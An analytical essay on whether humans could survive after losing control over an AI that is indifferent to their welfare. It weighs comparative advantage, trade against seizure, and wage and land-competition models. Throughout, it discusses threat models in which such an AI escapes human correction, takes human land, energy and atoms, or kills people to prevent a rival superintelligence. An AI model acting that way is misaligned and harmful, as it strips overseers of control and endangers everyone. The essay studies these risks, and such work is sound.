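# Comparative Advantage and Human Survival After Loss of Control over AI

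## What does it mean to survive without control of AI?

Comparative advantage is an economic principle that explains why two producers can both gain from trade even when one is better at making everything. The less capable producer can still have the lower opportunity cost for some good, meaning that it gives up less of other things to make it, and both can gain if each specializes. Some writers on artificial intelligence therefore hope that AI systems that outdo people at every task would still do better by trading with people than by getting rid of them. Others base their hope for human survival on what AI would lose by fighting humanity, or on how little the matter in human bodies is worth. These arguments matter most when people can no longer control the AI and its makers have failed to make it care about human welfare.

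### Control, capability and alignment

Loss of control here means that people can no longer correct, stop or overrule the AI systems that shape events. This is close to the usual meaning. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) reviewed existing definitions and found that most concern control of the AI itself, which is lost when oversight fails, or when a system operates outside human control or works to undermine it. They think this leaves out what people wanted control for. They define control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and on that definition humanity might keep what it cares about without directing the AI at all. The arguments for survival rely on roughly that possibility, in which people no longer command the machines but still have food, safety and perhaps freedom.

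Humans could also lose control of AI gradually, without a coup. Chin and colleagues discuss a version in which the economy, culture and states slowly become unresponsive to human preferences as AI takes over more of what people used to do. Markets, contracts and property titles would probably keep working for a while in that case, so arguments about trade would apply. After a sudden takeover, nobody could assume that any of those institutions still operated.

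According to Emory University (2025), the term "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) used to bring to mind film machines such as HAL and Skynet, but some major research labs now use it for a program that performs at least as well as expert humans at specific tasks. By that definition, AGI already exists. A broader definition is more useful for asking whether anyone still needs human labor, so AGI here means AI that can do essentially all the work people can do. The *Superintelligence FAQ* describes superintelligence as a mind much more intelligent than any human. Here it means AI far more capable than the best people in every field. An AGI could match a good worker and still be expensive to run, dependent on factories that people operate, and weak enough for people to defeat in a fight. An argument that people would survive such an AI may not hold for a superintelligence.

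Alignment is the degree to which an AI's goals include what is good for people. Misalignment and loss of control are separate conditions, although writers often treat them together. An aligned AI could escape all human control and still treat people well. People could also keep a badly aligned AI under firm control for years while it did useful work.

### Why the question is about an indifferent AI

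An indifferent AI neither values nor opposes human welfare for its own sake. An AI that cared about people would need no economic reason to spare them, and a hostile AI would accept a loss in order to harm them. Costs and benefits decide what an indifferent AI does, so arguments from trade and scarcity should be tested against that case. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute frames the problem this way in *But why would the AI kill us?*, an essay on why an AI "truly indifferent to humanity" would nonetheless destroy all life that began on Earth.

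Soares's answer holds only if more resources help the AI achieve its goals. An indifferent AI might never trouble anyone if its goal required only one warehouse of computers. But if its goal is insatiable, meaning that more resources can always serve it a little better, the AI always has a reason to take whatever it can easily get. Most of the dispute is about indifferent AIs with insatiable goals.

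An AI may not be exactly indifferent to human survival. One reply under *But why would the AI kill us?* argues that sparing people would require a powerful AI to give up so little that even a tiny preference for or against human survival would outweigh anything it gained by taking their resources. If so, exact indifference is a boundary case, and the practical question is whether an AI favors human survival or opposes it. The boundary case is still worth studying because any protection people have there would not depend on luck in how the AI's values turned out.

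### The remark about atoms and its reversal

The best-known statement of the danger comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the institute where Soares works. In a chapter for *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Oxford University Press), Yudkowsky (2008) described an AI that neither hates nor loves people but is still deadly to them, because "you are made out of atoms which it can use for something else".

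People usually quote the line without its context. The chapter describes an AI that has acquired molecular nanotechnology, machinery that builds things atom by atom and can copy itself. Yudkowsky imagines this happening about a week after a very fast AI learns to work out how proteins fold. The AI then has no use for robot armies, blackmail or economic pressure, because it can rearrange the matter of the solar system directly. So the remark was originally about an AI that needs nothing from people and can take matter apart with little effort. The trade-offs are different for a weaker AI that has to dig, haul and fight for what it uses.

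Some people arguing online about the remark reverse it, claiming that people are made of atoms that an AGI would not prefer to use. Human bodies are mostly oxygen, carbon and hydrogen, which are common elsewhere, and they make up a tiny share of the mass of the planets. Other matter is more plentiful or easier to collect, and taking it meets no resistance. Some extend the claim from bodies to human surroundings, including farmland, air and cities. A related claim is that the solar system is big enough for everyone, because so much matter and sunlight lies beyond the Earth that an AI could leave this one planet alone and lose very little.

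Soares argues in *But why would the AI kill us?* that the AI wouldn't have to settle for mining asteroids, as some suggest it should, because it could harvest the asteroids, the sun and the living world together. Harvesting the living world would be worthwhile if it yielded more energy than it took, and Soares thinks it plainly would. The AI could also kill people without aiming to. If it surrounded the sun with collectors to catch all the light (a structure known as a Dyson sphere), the Earth would freeze. Soares adds that the AI would have a motive to kill people that is unrelated to materials, because humanity could build a second superintelligence, which could be a real rival to the first.

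An AI with an insatiable goal might prefer asteroids to people and still use people eventually, just as a mining company that prefers rich ore comes back for poor ore when the rich ore runs out, if the poor ore is still worth digging. The preference only determines which it uses first. People would be permanently safe only if taking their atoms, land and sunlight always used up more of the AI's resources than it gained. The reversed claim is therefore fairly plausible for the early years but weak as a permanent guarantee. It also gives more reason to think an AI would spare human bodies than the air and sunlight they depend on.

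Soares's critics still have a point about scale. The reply under *But why would the AI kill us?* grants that burning the living world for energy would let an AI develop slightly faster, but calls this a rounding error for a very powerful AI. It treats the threat of a rival similarly, estimating that even a moderately advanced civilization could use far less than a trillionth of its resources to bring the chance of serious trouble from humans far below one in a billion. These are rough estimates. Even if they are right, they show only that killing people gains the AI very little, and an exactly indifferent AI would still have a reason to kill them and none to spare them. The reply therefore goes on to consider whether the AI would care a tiny amount.

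*What would power-seeking, misaligned AGI actually do?* rejects the pessimistic premise more broadly. It draws on evolutionary biology and game theory to argue that even a misaligned AGI is quite unlikely to subjugate or eradicate humanity, and would more probably cooperate with people or keep out of their way. Its evidence is how agents or groups tend to coexist when each is powerful relative to the other. The comparison may be fair for an AGI facing a humanity that still runs the power grid, but it is disputed whether people would still count as a powerful party after losing control to a superintelligence.

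### The reasons offered for survival

Leaving the details aside, people have proposed six reasons why such an AI might let humanity live:

- People are worth trading with, because even an AI that is better at everything gains by leaving some tasks to them.
- AI needs people, at least for a time, to run the mines, power stations and factories that keep its hardware going.
- People are costly to attack, because they have leverage: the ability to withhold something an AI needs, or to impose costs on it.
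- People are not worth consuming, since the AI can get matter and energy more cheaply elsewhere.
- People are cheap to indulge, so an AI with even a slight concern for them would let them be.
- People are interesting, and an AI that valued knowledge or novelty would want to keep them around.

The argument that an AI would spare people because doing so would take few of its resources assumes that it cares about them at least slightly, so it is not strictly indifferent. The hope that an AI would keep people alive because they are interesting depends on it valuing something they produce or exhibit, which is different from valuing their welfare. Yudkowsky and Soares discuss two versions of this hope in *Humans Are Almost Never the Most Efficient Solution*, on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The AI pioneer Jürgen Schmidhuber believed that an AI that liked simple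 explanations would love humans because they are so good at simplifying. xAI, the company Elon Musk founded, planned to make its AI care above all about truth and curiosity.

These reasons change in strength over time, which matters to anyone relying on several at once. Human labor, maintenance work and resistance all tend to count for less as AI grows more capable. The reason that sparing people takes few resources gets stronger as the AI grows richer, because providing for them takes a smaller share of what it owns. People might therefore be safe first because AI needed them and later because sparing them took almost none of its resources. But the later reason has to take effect before the earlier one lapses, and a gap of a few years between them would be long enough for people to be wiped out.

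### Work, survival and a good life

The debate often treats three different outcomes as one: people have some work that a human or machine will pay them for, people stay alive, and people live at least as well as they did before AI. Evidence for one is regularly presented as evidence for the others.

*What Will Remain for People to Do?* argues that some paid work would remain for people even if machines had an absolute advantage in every task, meaning that they could do each one with fewer resources than a person needs. It can still be more efficient to leave people the tasks in which they have a comparative advantage. *On comparative advantage and AGI* accepts this principle but notes that comparative advantage alone "doesn't mean you get to eat". The wage at which everyone finds work can be too low to live on.

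A person can gain from trading with an AI and still starve. A human body runs on about 100 watts, or 2.4 kilowatt-hours a day. Suppose an AI could do the most valuable work a person can do in a day at a total cost of one kilowatt-hour. It would then pay a person up to that amount for the same work. If they settle on 0.8 kilowatt-hours, both benefit, because the AI saves 0.2 and the worker gets 0.8 that they could not have got otherwise. But the worker still starves, because the subsistence wage, the pay that just buys the food, shelter and energy a person needs to stay alive, is at least three times what the job pays, even before counting shelter or the energy lost in growing food.

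Having work is therefore not enough for survival, and it isn't strictly necessary either. Someone who owned land or a share in the AI's output could live without a wage as long as the AI, or some power able to restrain it, respected their ownership.

Humans could also survive but live miserably. If Anyone Builds It argues that even if humans were the best available source of something an AI valued, the AI would have no reason to keep the particular people now living, or to keep anyone free and healthy. It could breed or clone the most productive humans and house them using as few resources as possible. The book compares this to how people treat chickens. Farmers keep a great many hens because they have no better way to get eggs, but many of those hens live in terrible conditions. Breeders have also produced meat chickens with breasts so large that some cannot walk.

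The standard for the third outcome is life before AI, which has to include more than food and medicine. Chin and colleagues' definition of control provides a useful test of whether people can still choose their own goals and reach them. If an AI gave a population food and medical care but never let people decide where to live or what to build, they would have survived but failed that test.

*Why I'm worried about job loss* identifies the same leap in arguments about the ordinary economy, from a correct statement about production to a prediction about broad welfare. It focuses instead on how many jobs there will be, what pay and bargaining power workers will have, and who will own the systems that generate the surplus. The answers are already uncertain while human governments can tax, legislate and enforce contracts. Once people have lost control, it is also uncertain whether anybody can make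 the AI pay the wage it agreed to.

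## What does the law of comparative advantage guarantee?

The idea that AI would find people worth trading with comes from a theorem about foreign trade that the economist David Ricardo published in 1817 in *On the Principles of Political Economy and Taxation*. In his example, England needs 100 men working for a year to make its cloth and 120 to make its wine. Portugal needs 90 for the same cloth and 80 for the same wine. Although Portugal is better at both, Ricardo argued that it should buy its cloth from England, because it gets more cloth by making wine and selling it than by moving workers from the vineyards to the looms.

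Suppose each country wants one batch of cloth and one of wine. Without trade, England uses 220 man-years of labor and Portugal 170. If England makes both batches of cloth, Portugal makes both batches of wine, and they swap one batch of cloth for one of wine, each country gets the same goods as before, but England uses only 200 man-years and Portugal 160.

### Ricardo's result and its proof

The general version needs only two producers and two goods. Suppose an AI takes *a* hours to make a unit of cloth and *b* hours to make a unit of wine, while a person takes *c* and *d* hours. To make a unit of wine, the AI gives up the *b/a* units of cloth it could have made in the same time, and the person gives up *d/c* units. These are their opportunity costs, and whoever has the lower one has the comparative advantage in wine. Assume the person has it, so *d/c* is less than *b/a*.

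Ricardo's result is that at any price for wine between *d/c* and *b/a* units of cloth, both can have more than they would have had alone, without working longer. To prove it, start with each of them working alone and making some of both goods, and call the price *p*. The person makes one more unit of wine, which means making *d/c* less cloth, and sells the wine to the AI for *p*. The person now has as much wine as before and *p* − *d/c* more cloth. The AI, having bought a unit of wine, makes one unit less, uses the time to make *b/a* units of cloth, and pays *p* of them to the person. It has as much wine as before and *b/a* − *p* more cloth. Both amounts are positive because the price lies between the two opportunity costs. (If either party makes less than a whole unit to begin with, the same steps work for a smaller quantity.)

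If the AI became a million times faster at both tasks, *a* and *b* would shrink by the same factor, so *b/a* would stay the same and the same trade would still leave both better off. So AI being better at everything wouldn't prove that people will have nothing to do. But the trade would matter much less to the AI, because it could make the extra cloth itself in a millionth of the time. And trade brings no gain if the opportunity costs are equal, or if the person can't make anything the AI wants.

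Yudkowsky doubts that the theorem offers any protection from a superintelligence. He explains the theorem with two invented countries that each want 30 hot dogs and 30 buns.

| | Time for 10 hot dogs | Time for 15 buns | Total without trade | Total with trade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freedonia | 6 hours | 4 hours | 26 hours | 25 hours |
| Sylvania | 10 hours | 10 hours | 50 hours | 45 hours |

Freedonia sells Sylvania 30 buns for 15 hot dogs. Freedonia spends 8 hours making the buns and would have spent 9 making the hot dogs, so it saves an hour. Sylvania spends 15 hours making the extra hot dogs and would have spent 20 baking the buns, so it saves five.

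The price in this example is two buns per hot dog. A hot dog costs Sylvania 1.5 buns to make and Freedonia 2.25, so any price in between would have benefited both. If the price were just above 1.5, nearly all the benefit would go to Freedonia. The theorem doesn't determine where in that range the price falls. A hopeful 2026 article on the economics website Econlib, which applies the theorem to AI, concedes that comparative advantage leaves open how the benefits are divided. People might get a small share because, according to *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026), they capture the value they add only if the AI can't get the same thing from other people. Billions of people offering similar work would undercut one another.

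### Trading and taking

In all these examples, the alternative to trading is working alone. Stuart Armstrong considers another alternative in *Comparative and absolute advantage in AI*. A person can use 10,000 joules of energy to make either a hamburger or a cat video. An AI needs 5 joules to make a hamburger and 20 to make a cat video. To make a video, the person gives up one hamburger and the AI gives up four, so the person has the comparative advantage in videos. If they swap one video for two hamburgers, the person gets the hamburgers for 10,000 joules instead of 20,000, and the AI gets the video for 10 joules instead of 20.

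The AI saved 10 joules by trading. If it had taken the 10,000 joules the person spent on the video, it could have made 500 videos. So the AI gains a thousand times as much energy by taking as by trading. If it lost only the trade when an attempt failed, an attempt would be worthwhile whenever the chance of success was better than about one in a thousand. (Armstrong's figure is one in fifty thousand, but that doesn't follow from the example's numbers.) The gap also widens as the AI improves. An AI ten times as efficient would save only one joule by trading and could make 5,000 videos with the energy it took.

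This is consistent with Ricardo's theorem, which compares trading with leaving each other alone and doesn't address whether one party could gain more by robbing the other. *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (Thompson, 2025) compares trade with theft in a model where an AI gains more by stealing than by trading unless people can punish the theft.

Strong countries usually trade with weak ones instead of invading them, but Armstrong thinks their reasons might not apply to an AI. Hardly any country is better than another at everything, and none by as much as the AI in the example. Most of a country's value is in its infrastructure and population, and after a war it takes time and effort to rebuild the infrastructure and win over the people. Governments also have to persuade their own elites and voters to fight. The AI wants energy, which is just as useful to it after a conquest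 as before.

### The conditions behind the theorem

Ricardo showed that specialization lets two parties produce more in total, and that both can benefit. *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* points out that the benefit to both depends on each party owning itself and being free to refuse. In the essay's "evil Ricardo" model, the dictator of England conquers Portugal and orders everyone there to make wine or cloth. The Portuguese die if they refuse, whereas in Ricardo's real model a country that refuses to trade goes back to supporting itself. The dictator should still assign the work by comparative advantage, because that gets the most out of the available labor, but whether the Portuguese benefit depends entirely on what the dictator wants.

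Yudkowsky observes that Ricardo's law doesn't stop owners from sending horses to glue factories once cars arrive. The essay agrees, but objects that this makes it sound as though comparative advantage failed the horses. Horses never chose to trade with their owners and couldn't opt out, so the theorem never covered them. I think the essay's framing is more useful because it directs attention to which of the theorem's conditions people would still meet.

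The theorem also assumes that both parties continue to exist. Sylvania has 50 hours of labor whether or not its workers eat. Real workers can starve even when they gain from trade, like the worker in the earlier example who earned only 0.8 kilowatt-hours a day.

Each party also has to keep its endowment, meaning the labor, land and energy it owns at the start. The essay on horses notes that, on Ricardo's model, European settlers could have grown richer by trading peacefully with Native Americans and leaving them their land. They could have grown richer still by taking it. A group may stop respecting another's property if their relative strength changes. People could also lose their endowment without violence, by selling land and resources to the AI bit by bit until they had nothing left to produce with.

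Transaction costs, the costs of arranging, supervising and enforcing an exchange, have to be smaller than the gains from it. In Armstrong's example, the trade stops making sense once the AI uses more than 10 joules asking for the video, waiting for it and checking it. A laptop drawing 50 watts uses that much in a fifth of a second. One commenter in the online debate compares hiring people to letting a toddler cook dinner with $77 worth of ingredients. The toddler's time is almost free, but the supervision and likely waste outweigh the help. A capable AI might find ways to supervise people that use few resources, so transaction costs could stay below the gains for some tasks for quite a while.

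Human work also has to be the cheapest source of whatever the AI wants. Yudkowsky illustrates this with someone who hopes to get $77 from the billionaire Bernard Arnault by selling him an Oreo cookie. Even if Arnault wants a cookie and would get more than $77 of value from it, he won't pay that much if he can buy one for less elsewhere. Similarly, an AI might value a human service highly and still pay almost nothing for it if it could build a machine or run another copy of itself to do the job more cheaply.

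The usual reply is that AI can't do everything at once because compute is scarce. Econlib compares AI to a master weaver in nineteenth-century Lancashire, who is better than the apprentice at every task but leaves the apprentice to wind the bobbins because winding them would take time away from the loom. Similarly, compute used to talk to a radiologist's patients and other doctors could instead read thousands of scans. The comparison works as long as masters are scarce, but anyone with spare chips can run another copy of an AI. Econlib answers that chips are approaching physical limits, with perhaps a 140-fold improvement in density still to come. Even if that is right, it limits how much computing fits on a chip, not how many chips an AI could build.

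The last condition is that the parties don't compete for the same inputs. Ricardo's two countries each use their own labor and capital, and he was clear that the result depended on this. If capital and labor could move freely, he wrote, it would be better for England's capitalists and for consumers in both countries "that the wine and the cloth should both be made in Portugal". In his example, two batches of each good take 390 man-years without trade, 360 with trade, and 340 if all the work happens in Portugal at Portuguese productivity. Ricardo thought capital mostly stayed in its own country because owners disliked leaving home and trusting themselves to a foreign government.

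English workers could have followed the capital to Portugal, but people can't become as productive as an AI by moving to where it is. The energy, land and metal they use, however, can go to the AI. A comment under *AGI will not make labor worthless* explains that if AIs can fully replace people and need fewer physical resources, people have a comparative advantage "only in theory", because it makes more sense to use the resources that keep them alive to produce more AI labor. The AI in Armstrong's example wouldn't need to steal energy. It gets 500 times as many videos from the same amount as a person does, so it could outbid anyone.

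A reply to that comment calls full replacement "a very big if" and points out that top chess players still have jobs although chess engines are cheaper and play much better. That is a fair point about an economy where people are the customers. Spectators pay to watch humans because they care who is playing, and an indifferent AI might not care.

### The dispute over Krier's demonstration

In 2025, people argued publicly about these conditions after Séb Krier posted an interactive tool that divides work between ten people and ten AIs. The hosts of the podcast Justified Posteriors introduce Krier in the episode *Seb Krier on AGI, the Coasean Singularity, and EDM* as policy lead for AGI at Google DeepMind, speaking in a personal capacity. The tool shows that total output is highest if people keep some of the tasks, even when the AIs are far better at everything. For instance, the AIs might do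 research while people make furniture or work as therapists.

Simon Lermen criticized the tool in a blog post, reading it as endorsing the idea that comparative advantage would give people jobs alongside a superintelligence. Lermen objected that the number of AIs need not stay at ten, since their owners can keep adding more. People also want handmade furniture and therapy from each other, so these give the AI nothing to buy. And the theorem gives no reason to expect the more productive side to leave the other any power or treat it well.

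A defender of Krier replied that the post was explicitly about AGI, not superintelligence. The defender argued that it is reasonable to raise comparative advantage when others predict that the next generation of AI will cause huge unemployment, and that not every remark about AI is an answer to Yudkowsky. Lermen answered that the tool had a section on superintelligence, and that even its AGI section gave the AIs a thousandfold lead in research.

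In *On comparative advantage and AGI*, Charles Dillon also thought that Lermen had read too much into comparative advantage and was attacking a position nobody held. Krier had acknowledged under the original post that comparative advantage isn't enough to ensure that people flourish. But Dillon didn't find the theorem reassuring either, since it doesn't guarantee a living wage. He thinks people in these arguments disagree mostly about how cheap and capable AI will become, and much less about economics.

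Lermen argued that the conditions for comparative advantage weren't met. The response was that in theory it almost always applies, but that this hardly matters when human wages can fall to zero anyway. The two sides were using "apply" differently. Comparative advantage nearly always applies in the sense that opportunity costs nearly always differ, but whether the weaker party benefits from those differences depends on the conditions about ownership, inputs and survival.

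The defense of Krier is therefore good, but limited. An AGI that is expensive to run, in a country where courts still enforce contracts and people still buy most of the goods, comes fairly close to meeting Ricardo's conditions, but a superintelligence that nobody can overrule does not. Even for AGI, an analysis that holds the number of AIs fixed leaves out what may be the biggest change, the growth in that number. *Post-AGI economics as if nothing ever happens* makes the broader criticism that economists tend to adjust a few parameters and assume that the structure of the economy will stay the same.

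### What the theorem establishes

Where its conditions hold, the theorem gives people some security. Suppose they securely own enough land and energy to support themselves, and can refuse any offer. However capable the AI is, an offer to trade can't leave them worse off as a group, since they could refuse it and live as they did before. If dealing with people also takes little of the AI's time and resources, there will probably be some offer worth making, because their opportunity costs and the AI's are unlikely to be exactly equal.

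But people need that ownership before they start trading, and trade doesn't supply it. Armstrong concludes that comparative advantage will lead the AI to trade with people if they already have guarantees to protect themselves, but that it provides no extra security if they don't.

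## Could human work still earn enough to live on?

Ricardo's theorem doesn't determine how high wages will be, and a person with no land or savings has to live on a wage. Several economists and bloggers have tried to work out what people would earn once AI could do every job. Most of them assume that people still own the AI and govern themselves, so they describe a world before loss of control. But if wages could fall below subsistence even in that world, work would protect people even less after loss of control.

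### Limited compute, and the exception for energy

In the widely discussed *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, the economics blogger Noah Smith (2024) accepts that AI may become better than people at every task, but thinks most people might still have well-paid jobs, many of them similar to the jobs of 2024. His argument, like the Econlib article's, relies on compute being scarce.

Suppose an AI doctor produces $1,000 of value in a one-hour appointment, while a human doctor would produce $200. If the compute used for that appointment could instead produce $2,000 in electrical engineering, using it for the appointment gives up $1,000. The AI and the human produce more, $2,200 in total, if the AI does the engineering and the human doctor sees the patient.

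The argument works only if something limits the amount of AI without also limiting people. Smith thinks compute does, because human brains and muscles use none of it. Readers objected that compute would become extremely cheap. Smith answered that abundance doesn't weaken the argument, because as AI produces more, people have more to spend and AI's best uses become more valuable. In a society that produces $10 million per person each year, rich customers would readily pay $300 for a haircut.

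Energy is the exception, because people and AI both need it. Smith grants that AI's owners could bid up the price of energy until other people couldn't afford fuel or even food. If more energy were all it took to make more compute, "it could make economic sense to starve human beings". Smith points to milder precedents, such as the farming companies that use most of the Colorado River's water and sometimes leave nearby households short. But he expects governments to step in before people starve. He also thinks chip factories limit compute more than energy does, since the cost of building one doubles about every four years (Rock's law).

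In *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies*, Steve Newman objected that Smith had switched from an economic argument, in which comparative advantage secures people's work, to a political one, in which governments have to secure it. Newman also pointed out that most jobs use up valuable inputs as well as time. A patient would rather have an AI surgeon with a higher success rate, and a delivery company would rather give its van to a safer AI driver, even if the human alternatives charged very little.

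The two then discussed it by email, published as *Conversation with Noah Smith*. Newman asked why a ruler who cared only about material wealth wouldn't discard humanity and put everything into chip factories, using farmland for solar panels and farm robots to clear ground for building. Smith replied that it depends on whether technology can turn energy into compute that easily. Newman said that Rock's law makes each new generation of factory more expensive but doesn't stop anyone from building more of the previous generation, and Smith agreed.

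Smith and Newman eventually also agreed on the conditions under which people could avoid destitution. If some natural limit restricts the number of AIs, there should be plenty of work for people. If not, governments could cap the electricity that data centers use, or share out the income from natural resources. Without any of these, many people could become destitute, although Smith added that this would also require AI to replace human skills of every kind. Newman doubted that a serious natural limit would appear. When Smith reposted the essay in 2026, he added a preface calling for laws to stop AI from taking too much of the land and energy that people need. Such laws are a reasonable answer to unemployment, but they require a government that can overrule whoever runs the data centers, and people no longer have one after losing control over AI.

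### Restrepo's wage formula

In *We Won't be Missed*, the Yale economist Pascual Restrepo (2025) worked out wages in a model of the whole economy. He defines AGI as the knowledge of how to do every kind of work with a finite amount of compute. This includes physical work, because computers can control machines. "Compute" includes energy where necessary. Restrepo also assumes that total compute grows without limit.

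People and AI can each do any kind of work. If replacing an hour of human work takes *α* units of compute, then *L* hours of labor and *Q* units of compute together produce the equivalent of *L* + *Q/α* hours of human work.

Restrepo calls work a bottleneck if the economy can't keep growing without more of it. Formally, if total output grows without limit, then either the amount of bottleneck work or the value of one more unit of it also grows without limit. Likely examples are producing energy, feeding people and delivering goods. Work is supplementary if output can keep growing while the amount of that work stays fixed and its price stays within bounds. Restrepo suggests crafts, hospitality and perhaps academic economics as examples of supplementary work.

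In the end, AI does some of every kind of bottleneck work, while people either work alongside it or do supplementary work. Suppose instead that AI produced all the energy and people made all the deliveries. Because compute keeps growing and the number of people doesn't, energy would become ever more plentiful while deliveries limited growth. Eventually it would be worth moving some compute to deliveries. Restrepo notes that this is consistent with Ricardo, whose example requires only one of the two countries to specialize fully. When one country is much larger, it makes both goods, and its costs set the price.

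A price equal to the AI's own opportunity cost gives people the best possible terms. Under Ricardo's theorem, the price can fall anywhere between the two sides' opportunity costs, and at this end of the range people get the whole gain from the trade. If they are still poor, it is because AI can do their work so cheaply, and bargaining harder wouldn't help.

To find the wage, Restrepo measures each skill in compute-equivalent units (CEU). A skill's CEU is the compute needed to replace an hour of the most compute-hungry work that people with that skill can do. In the simplest case, where all work is a bottleneck, an hour of labor is worth the same as the compute it saves. The economy then has one pool of resources, made up of its actual compute and the compute-equivalent of its workers. Doubling all inputs doubles output, so total output is *A* times the size of the pool, where *A* is what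 one more unit of compute produces. In a competitive market, a worker earns what an hour of their work adds:

*W* = *A* × CEU

Suppose 1,000 people can each do bookkeeping, which takes an AI 10 units of compute an hour, or nursing, which takes it 1,000. They save the most compute by nursing, so their CEU is 1,000. If a unit of compute produces two cents' worth of output, each earns $20 an hour. Together, their work is equivalent to a million units of compute. If the economy's computers supply another million units, workers receive half of all income. If the computers supply 99 million, each worker still earns $20 an hour, but together they receive only 1% of all income.

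Wages therefore stay positive because compute always has another use, but labor's share of income approaches zero because compute grows and the workforce doesn't. Restrepo puts the world's present computing capacity at about 10²¹ operations per second and cites an estimate that it could eventually reach 10⁵⁴. Even if a brain matches 10¹⁸ operations per second, the top of his range, eight billion brains would supply only about one part in 10²⁶ of that eventual capacity. If half of all workers stopped working today, the economy would collapse, but in the AGI economy hardly anything would change, which is the result his paper's title refers to.

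People who do supplementary work that has not been automated earn less than *A* × CEU, because if they earned more, it would be profitable to automate the work. The work remains human because so many people are available to do it that their wages are too low to justify using compute instead.

Restrepo's basic model contradicts Smith's claim that AI's opportunity cost rises without limit. In the model, the value of a unit of compute settles at *A*, so wages level off. An extended version, in which AI also does scientific research, is more favorable to Smith's view. Discoveries then make all inputs more productive, which implies that wages rise with technology even as labor's share of income disappears.

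The transition to this outcome could be difficult for workers. If compute limits automation, Restrepo finds that wages adjust gradually and total wages rise throughout. If know-how is the limit, AI takes over each task as soon as someone discovers how to automate it. Workers whose skills are still scarce can earn a large premium, but they lose it suddenly once AI can do the last of their tasks.

Physical work might stay scarce for longer. Marc Bara (2025), in *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model*, notes that movement and perception, which people find easy, often take far more computation than mathematics or logic. If AI can never do some essential physical task, or if compute stops growing before it can, workers keep a fixed share of income. In Bara's numerical example, AI takes over mental work after about 11.5 years and physical work after about 92, and workers receive half of all income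 in between. But the example assumes that compute grows by only 22% a year, and if it doubled every year, AI would take over physical work after about 27 years.

### Would wages be higher than before AGI?

A positive wage might still be too low to live on, but Restrepo argues that workers as a group would earn at least as much as they did before AGI. If a small, representative group of workers moved to a zone without AGI and produced things the old way, they would make what they made before. The rest of the economy would lose the group's contribution, which equals their current wages. If the market was already using everyone efficiently, the move can't increase total output, so their current wages must be at least as high as their old ones.

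This argument assumes that compute and human skill are the only scarce resources. Restrepo acknowledges that it fails if land, energy or other inputs are also limited, because the workers in the zone would have to compete with the AGI economy for them. He gives two reasons not to worry much. AGI would help expand the supply of land and energy, and even if it didn't, people would still gain overall because "we own these other factors just as we own labor". Rents would then rise as wages fell. But people who owned no land would not receive those rents, and after loss of control, owners could not count on keeping their land.

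Matthew Barnett starts from the scarce resources that Restrepo sets aside. In a January 2025 essay for the research group Epoch AI, he put the chance that human wages fall below subsistence at roughly 1 in 3 within 20 years and 2 in 3 within 100. These are personal guesses. He doesn't predict starvation, because people could live on dividends, government support or charity.

His argument uses a standard equation for total output:

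*Y* = *Z* × *L*ᵃ × *K*ᵇ × *T*ᶜ

Here *Z* is the level of technology, *L* is labor, *K* is capital such as machines and buildings, and *T* is land or any other input that investment can't increase. The exponents are positive and add up to 1. AGI that can replace people in every job counts as labor, so copying it increases *L*. If labor and capital grow together while land stays fixed, each worker has less land to work with and adds less to output. For example, if *c* is 0.1 and both labor and capital grow a thousandfold, output grows about five-hundredfold and the wage halves.

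That is a small fall for so much growth, and technology that doubled output would make up for it. Barnett agrees that innovation may keep wages steady or raise them for many years, but he thinks it must eventually slow down. Productivity growth of just 1% a year would multiply output per worker by about 10¹²⁹ over 30,000 years, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

The equation also has a harsher implication for food. A worker earns *aY/L* and a unit of land earns *cY/T*, so the wage is enough to rent (*a/c*) × (*T/L*) units of land. This amount does not depend on technology. If AI multiplies the workforce by a thousand, a day's pay rents a thousandth as much land as before, however rich the economy has become. People could buy plenty of software but very little food, unless farmers learned to grow the same amount on a thousandth of the land.

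When all workers are people, wages can't stay below subsistence for long, because some workers die and the shortage of labor pushes wages back up. Barnett points out that AGI removes this floor, because AIs replace the workers who die. The lowest sustainable wage then becomes the cost of running an AI, which could be much less than the cost of feeding a person.

Dillon notes that even today's labor markets don't guarantee a living. About a fifth of people in Africa are undernourished, and some people with cognitive disabilities could find work only at wages far below the legal minimum. Dillon suggests that everyone would be in that position next to a sufficiently capable AI.

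Some critics say Barnett should have counted AI as capital. Machines have raised wages since the Industrial Revolution because someone had to operate them, and cheaper products created new demand. This fits AI that needs human direction, but not AGI as Barnett defines it, which can also direct the work and do any new jobs that appear.

Restrepo and Barnett therefore disagree about whether AI will be limited by resources that people need and nobody can expand. Barnett can accept *W* = *A* × CEU, but he expects *A* to fall and food to become expensive as land and energy run short. He thinks the shortages Smith treats as an exception will be normal.

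### Bidding for a field

A simple calculation illustrates how AI could outbid someone for the land that feeds them. A person needs about 100 watts of food energy. If a crop turns 1% of the sunlight it receives into food energy, that person needs 10 kilowatts of sunlight. Solar panels that are 20% efficient would turn the same sunlight into 2 kilowatts of electricity.

The 1% figure overstates how efficiently crops turn sunlight into food, so it understates how much sunlight it takes to feed a person. A hectare of corn that yields 10 tonnes a year receives an average of about 2,000 kilowatts of sunlight and stores about 5 kilowatts of it in grain, an efficiency of about 0.25%. At that rate, growing one person's food takes 40 kilowatts of sunlight, which solar panels could turn into 8 kilowatts of electricity.

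Even on the generous figure, the comparison is bad for people. Someone who works 40 hours a week still has to eat during the other 128. The land that feeds them could generate 336 kilowatt-hours of electricity a week, or 8.4 for every hour they work. If an AI can do an hour's worth of the same work on less than that, it gets more work out of the land than the person and can pay a higher rent. At one kilowatt-hour, it would get 8.4 times as much work from the same land.

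The calculation leaves out the cost of the panels, chips and robots, which makes the AI look cheaper than it is. It also leaves out the person's housing, clothes and heating. Nobody would bid for the field while there were better places for panels, such as deserts, or while the world was short of chips instead of electricity. The example therefore supports Smith in the early years, if chip factories are the tighter limit. Once AI can build chips and panels as fast as they are needed, the example supports Barnett.

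### Did horses face the same problem?

Horses are the usual test case, because machines took over their work and their numbers fell. Citing Our World in Data, Dillon reports that the number of horses has fallen by 40% worldwide since 1890 and by 90% in Europe. People now keep horses largely for entertainment. Smith attributes the decline to competition for scarce resources. Horse feed became cheaper over the period, but city land for stables and the time people spent looking after horses became more valuable in other uses.

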